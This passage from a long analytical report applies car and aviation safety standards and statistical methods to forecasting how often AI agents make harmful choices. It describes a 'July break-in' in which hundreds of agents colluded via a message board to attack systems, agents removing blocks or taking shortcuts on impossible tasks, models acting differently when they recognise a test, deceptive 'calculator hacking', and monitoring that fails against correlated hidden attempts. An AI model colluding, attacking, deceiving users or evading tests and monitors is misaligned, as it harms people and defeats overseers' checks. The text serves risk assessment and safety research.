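A criterion of this kind can distinguish between agents A and B. Suppose that each meets a blocked task once every ten hours, or 100 times in 1,000 hours. Agent A makes a harmful choice in 10 per cent of those tasks and agent B in 0.1 per cent:

- Agent A: 100 × 0.1 = 10 harmful choices per 1,000 hours
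- Agent B: 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 harmful choices per 1,000 hours

With a limit of one per 1,000 hours, B would pass and A would fail. The rating therefore reflects propensity, because the rate depends on both how often the triggering condition arises and how often the agent responds to it harmfully.

The limit is harder to apply to agents. BMW's example works because a driver is ready to correct the car, and Werling and colleagues say the approach stops working once drivers no longer have to watch the road. Many agents work without anyone watching. A company running 20,000 copies of agent B at once would also expect two harmful choices an hour, even though B passed. A limit for agents would have to account for how many are running and whether anyone can undo what they do.

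The steering limiter has no perfect equivalent for an agent either. A company could block an agent from sending any brake software that a person hadn't signed, and then accept a modest rate of smaller errors. But an agent might try to remove that block, whereas a lane-keeping system never tries to remove its limiter.

Even for cars, ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn an acceptable rate for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts, according to Werling and colleagues. They add that ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, doesn't solve the problem because it assumes that engineers already have a target error rate for the AI component.

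### The missing definition of exposure

Putze and colleagues checked whether engineers could use ISO 21448's terms for calculations, and found several that they couldn't. The standard takes "exposure" from ISO 26262, where it means being in a situation that can be hazardous if it coincides with a failure mode. That definition doesn't fit ISO 21448, which deals with behaviour that involves no failure. They propose replacing the failure mode in the definition with the hazardous behaviour under analysis.

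The standard uses a separate term, "occurrence", for the probability of encountering a triggering condition during operation. This term appears in a diagram and a note, but not among the formal definitions. The standard doesn't define "hazardous behaviour", although its definition of a triggering condition depends on that term. Deriving the meaning from the standard's diagrams would be circular, because they explain hazardous behaviour in terms of triggering conditions. Putze and colleagues propose defining it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

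With these repairs, the two terms would separate questions that are easy to confuse in the July case. "Occurrence" would describe how often agents met impossible tasks. "Exposure" would describe how often they were in a position where an attack could hurt someone, for example because they could reach a server that controls brakes. If impossible tasks make up 22 per cent of an agent's work and such servers are within reach for 1 per cent of the time, the two coincide in

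0.22 × 0.01 = 0.22 per cent

of its work, provided they are unrelated. For an agent that reacts to an impossible task by looking for a way out, they clearly aren't.

### When an agent helps to create the temptation

The definition of a triggering condition is broad enough to include a tempting situation. The condition only has to start a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. It doesn't have to be physical, like ice or rain, so an impossible task or a blocked brake check also qualifies.

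An invitation from another agent is harder to classify. It comes from outside the agent that reads it, as a sudden downpour comes from outside a car, but OpenAI's own system produced it. Whether it counts as a triggering condition depends on whether the engineer defines the system as one agent or all of them.

The definition can change the result greatly. Suppose a company gives 1,000 agents impossible tasks, and one of them decides to attack somebody and invites others to help. If 500 agents read the invitation and 90 per cent of them accept, there are 451 attackers. A company that had tested its agents one at a time, without a message board, might have measured a rate of 1 in 1,000 and expected a single attacker. That rate would be correct for isolated agents but useless for predicting the group's behaviour.

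Automated cars have a milder form of this problem. Putze and colleagues criticise a method that used human drivers' journeys to estimate how often automated cars would meet certain scenarios. They point out that the frequency depends on the automated system itself. For example, a car that follows others too closely will meet more emergencies, so engineers would be wrong to treat each one as bad luck.

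An engineer could deal with this by limiting triggering conditions to circumstances that existed before any of the agents acted. Impossible tasks and a faulty package server would qualify, while the message board and the invitations would count as the system's behaviour. But testers would have to run large groups of agents together for days, because that behaviour wouldn't appear in a short test of one agent.

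A company that uses another firm's agent can't always draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings in the same place. If it runs one agent among many that belong to strangers, the other agents' messages are part of the surroundings. The company could then reasonably treat an invitation from another agent as a triggering condition and test how often its own agent accepts one.

### What each method would ask about the July break-in

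| Method | Question | Does it need a probability for the agents' choice? |
|---|---|---|
| *MIL-STD-882E*, hardware matrix | How likely is a break-in across all the agents that OpenAI runs? | Yes, as part of the probability of the mishap |
| *MIL-STD-882E*, control categories | What could the agents control, including after an escape, and could anyone step in? | No |
| *MIL-STD-882E*, remaining protections | Once the agents had decided to attack, how many independent protections were left? | No |
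| Smith's fault tree | If the agents always attack, how likely are the remaining barriers to fail? | No, it assumes a value of 1, but it needs probabilities for the barriers |
| FAA guidance | How important were the agents in causing or preventing the harm? | No |
| DO-178C | What is the worst that the agents could do? | No |
| ISO 21448 | Which conditions led the agents to attack, and how often is such behaviour acceptable? | Yes, if the acceptance criterion is a rate |

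## Can a rate measured in tests predict how often it happens in use?

An acceptance criterion limits how often harmful behaviour may happen in use, but a propensity test only counts how often it happens in the test. To get from one to the other, a company can multiply three numbers:

expected harmful choices = runs × share of runs that meet the situation × propensity in that situation

This is the n × c × w from the first section. Here n is the number of runs in which the situation arises, and c is one because the situation includes the access needed to do harm.

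Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a year, and one run in 10,000 resembles AISI's simulated supply-chain test. Both figures are invented. From those 100 runs, the company should expect about 6 attacks a year at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 6.3 per cent, or about 29 at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29.2 per cent. The share of runs that resemble the test matters more than the choice between the two models. With Astra, the company would expect about 2,900 attacks a year if the share were one in 100, and one attack every three or four years if it were one in a million.

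### Which of the three numbers has anyone measured?

A developer can count runs from its own logs. Testers have measured propensity, though only in a few artificial situations. Nobody has published the share of runs in which agents in real use meet an impossible task or a blocked check.

A developer can estimate the rate of misbehaviour in use directly, without knowing what share of situations are tempting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. Because the conversations were a random sample of real traffic, tempting situations came up about as often as they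 do in use.

The researchers checked their forecasts against what happened after release. Over 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though that may be largely because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. A harder test is to beat the simple assumption that each rate will stay the same as with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but not on the measure of overall accuracy that the researchers had fixed in advance. It was more useful where rates changed, doing better in 8 of the 11 categories that moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

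The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error came mainly from differences between the software that generated the test replies and the software in the product, not from the conversations themselves. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

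Agents are harder to simulate because one run may involve hundreds of calls to tools, and an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to forecast. The researchers used a second model to generate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. When this simulator could consult the original records, the code and other aids, an AI judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was only 11.6 per cent. This is encouraging for ordinary coding work, but it doesn't show that a simulator could reproduce a message board with a thousand agents on it.

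### How much does a clean test prove?

An agent that never makes a harmful choice in a test may still have a rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful choice in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent makes no harmful choices in 300 trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of harmful choices is at most 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, the company's 100 dangerous runs a year would still include one harmful choice on average. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a harmful choice. A single harmful choice in n trials would raise the upper limit on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

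Running three million trials is more practical for agents than for cars. If each trial takes ten minutes, a thousand copies running in parallel finish in three weeks. Finding three million different situations is harder. A tester who repeats one situation 300 times learns a lot about it but very little about any other.

In the office tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the rate of shortcuts depended heavily on the task. The 1,680 runs covered only seven tasks, and three of them produced 73 of the 86 shortcuts. Agents took the shortcut in about 10 per cent of runs on those three tasks and 1.4 per cent on the other four. A tester who had built only the other four would have reported a rate less than a third of the published 5.1 per cent, and the large number of runs would have made it look precise. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that treating their results as estimates of risk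 in deployment could be misleading.

### The approval trap

Car makers have the same problem with the whole vehicle. If a car meets one pedestrian an hour and drives 400 hours a year, 7,500 cars would need a year to reach three million encounters. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for building an automated car first and then proving its safety only by driving it, which would take a large fleet many years.

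Their way out is to build the system from redundant parts and test the parts. In their simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The engineers estimate each sensor's failure probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of encounters plus two:

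p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002

The added one keeps a sensor with a clean record from counting as perfect. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one failure in 90,000 encounters, from a test of only 1,000. Engineers who tested the car as a whole would need about 100,000 successful stops to arrive at the same estimate. (The 3/n limit would require about 270,000, because it asks for 95 per cent confidence rather than a best estimate.)

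The saving depends on multiplying the probabilities, which is correct only if the sensors fail independently. BMW's engineers assume this "in this first analysis" because the three sensors work in different ways. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may be hidden from all three. If this happens in one encounter in 10,000, the car fails about ten times as often as predicted, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of including no such case.

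### Why copies of one model are a poor substitute for three sensors

A company could try the same design with agents. Suppose three agents vote on every action, an action needs two votes, and each agent approves a harmful action once in 1,000 times. If they err independently, a harmful action gets through about three times in a million. If they are copies of one model and always err on the same cases, the rate is once in 1,000, the same as with a single agent.

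Partial dependence is nearly as bad. Even if only a tenth of each agent's errors come from something that misleads all three, harmful actions get through about once in 10,000 times, more than 30 times the rate calculated by assuming their errors are independent.

In the July break-in, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one attack, hundreds of them on the same day. The timing suggests that dependence between agents can be strong. The total alone doesn't prove this, because 1,200 independent agents, each with a 58 per cent chance of attacking, would be expected to give about the same number. The agents were mostly copies of one model, so many might have reacted alike even without a message board, and we can't tell from this case how much of their similar behaviour came from shared training and how much from the messages.

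Dependence between runs also changes how attacks are spread across years, even if the average is correct. Suppose there is a 6.3 per cent chance each year that the agents attack in all 100 of the company's dangerous runs, and that otherwise none of them attacks. The expected number is still 6.3 attacks a year. But the company would see 100 attacks in about one year out of 16 and none in the others, so it would learn very little from a first year without attacks.

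A reviewer based on another developer's model might share fewer of the first agent's weaknesses. To rate harm as less likely for that reason, the company would have to test both models on the same cases and count how often both fail on the same case.

### When an agent can tell that it is being tested

All these calculations assume that agents behave the same way in a test as in use. Williams and colleagues used a detector based on GPT-5.2 to classify records of the same model's work as coming from a test or from real use. It classed between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The tests were recognisable from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

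Suppose an agent is equally good at telling the difference, and makes a harmful choice in 1 per cent of cases when it believes it is being tested and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. Its rate in the test and in use would then be about:

- test: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 1.1 per cent
- use: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 ≈ 9.6 per cent

The test would be wrong by a factor of nearly nine, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't help.

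The 1 and 10 per cent figures are invented, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. In 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of runs in alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that someone was evaluating its alignment, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. The effect could also go the other way, if an agent attacks a target because it thinks the target is simulated. Evaluators can't correct a rate for test awareness without knowing whether awareness raises or lowers it.

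More realistic tests reduce the problem. In the simulated conversations, all three of OpenAI's measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the records of their office tests and found only 11 clear signs of awareness in 1,680 runs. The agent took the shortcut in one of those 11 cases. However, this search could only detect awareness that the agent had expressed in writing.

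### New versions and situations nobody sampled

A rate measured in tests applies only to the version of the model tested, so a forecast based on Sol would be far too low for Astra. Even for the same model, conditions of use change. OpenAI's researchers found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next, though updates to the product's instructions may explain part of this.

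A tester has to predict behaviour in an untested situation from behaviour in other situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved limits on such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent always chooses the action it expects to work best, given its internal model of the world, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where people have observed it.

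Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. Observers know everything about how the treatments turn out, but two different internal pictures fit those observations perfectly. The doctors then want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure is fixed at a new level by a second drug. The predicted success rates, worked out from the equations in the example, are:

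| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, either picture | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first picture | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second picture | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first picture would give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with the second would give them treatment 0. The two behave identically until the new patients arrive, so no one could tell them apart before then, however long they watched.

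Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule a choice out. In the simplest case, let q be the share of observed cases in which the new condition already held, and let s and s* be the success rates of two choices in those cases. The observer can be certain that the agent won't make the choice with rate s* only if

q × (1 + s − s*) > 1

If one choice succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, q must be above 56 per cent. Even if one always succeeds and the other always fails, the condition must have held in more than half of the observations. For the medical AI, the left side is only 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which is too low to rule out either treatment.

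The proof limits how certain a tester can be, but the tester may still have good reasons to think one choice more likely. It also concerns an idealised agent, whereas real agents often choose differently when they face the same situation twice. But it does mean that watching the update agent stop at every blocked check in the office can't by itself guarantee that it will stop when a new kind of check blocks it on the road.

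### Extrapolating from near misses

Some rare behaviour gives advance warning, because a model can come close to it without doing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast behaviour that a test is too small to contain. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model shows the behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did so once. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and find that for the riskiest prompts the share of prompts S that score above ψ roughly follows a straight line:

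ln S = aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts. In practice, −ln p shrinks by a constant ratio each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The figures here are invented, and the last two rows are forecasts:

| One prompt in | Has a p of at least | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 2.0 |

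A test with 1,000 prompts would probably include none with a p much above 1 per cent, but the line implies that wider use will include some.

In tests of requests for dangerous information, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of these tests. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being shut down. When no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, their forecasts of how often a prompt would do so were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method. These forecasts are useful for such rare events, but choosing an answer to a question is very different from taking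 an action with tools.

Jones and colleagues tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, and assumed that the prompts in use come from the same population as those in the test. The forecast can be too low when the riskiest prompts don't fit the pattern of the others. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later took real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the risk for all eleven models.

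They trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation among the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. If the true relation is curved instead of straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. If use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, the forecast is too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. For example, if one prompt in a hundred million defeats a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of them, while ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred.

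Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that its behaviour on common inputs better indicates its worst behaviour on rare ones. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial tasks. It is still unknown whether the method would work for a capable agent with real tools.

Another approach is to make rare events common during the test and correct for it afterwards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Suppose the normal model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in ten. In 500 samples the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful answers. If each was a thousand times less likely under the normal model, it counts for a thousandth:

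(50 / 500) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 in 10,000

By the 3/n rule, a tester without this method would need 30,000 samples without a failure to show that the rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000. But the result applies to only one prompt, and making the unsafe version of the model requires access to its internals. Schwarzer and Niekum add that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous, which is a serious objection if the agent can reach real systems.

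In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare behaviour using only the model's replies. They start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate similar prompts from them and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth and a fifth of the final sample meets the definition of the behaviour, its probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. They applied the method to overlong and repetitive answers, and stress that the probabilities are not estimates of how often these happen in use, since the prompts come from a mathematical construction rather than from users. The method can therefore compare two models on equal terms, but it can't supply the missing share of real runs.

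### What does "very low" rest on?

Developers also publish overall ratings in words. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed the report. Anthropic's later ratings kept close to that wording:

| Date | Subject | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
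| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes situations | Low |

The pilot report's rating of "very low" covers only the risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An update agent that switched off one brake check in ten could kill people without changing that rating.

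The evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview considers experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training, and capabilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people can't follow. If a model can't deceive its testers, their other evidence is more trustworthy. Anthropic said it did not believe that the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. But the update on Mythos Preview reports errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic considered these errors minor for that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

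Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk rating on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk the company had already rated as very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that the rating follows from the findings. Comparing a new model with a known one saves work and is reasonable if the two are similar, but an error in the first assessment carries over to the second.

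In August, Anthropic raised its rating for high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The underlying risk report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. It separates misalignment that Anthropic has already seen from unknown kinds, and considers how likely each kind is, how much harm it could do and whether safeguards would stop it. This resembles the three-factor estimate, but the report rates the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so they can't be multiplied.

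Much of the argument depends on the claim that models probably cannot misbehave covertly. If that is true, the fact that Anthropic has not found severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it. The report also argues that a model would have to attempt harm many times and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. But if whatever hides one attempt hides them all, the chance is only 50 per cent, the same as for a single attempt.

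None of these ratings has a published probability, so nobody can say whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times. It is also hard to say what evidence would prove either rating wrong. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, but because it was a number, the company's researchers could measure the error and look for the reason.
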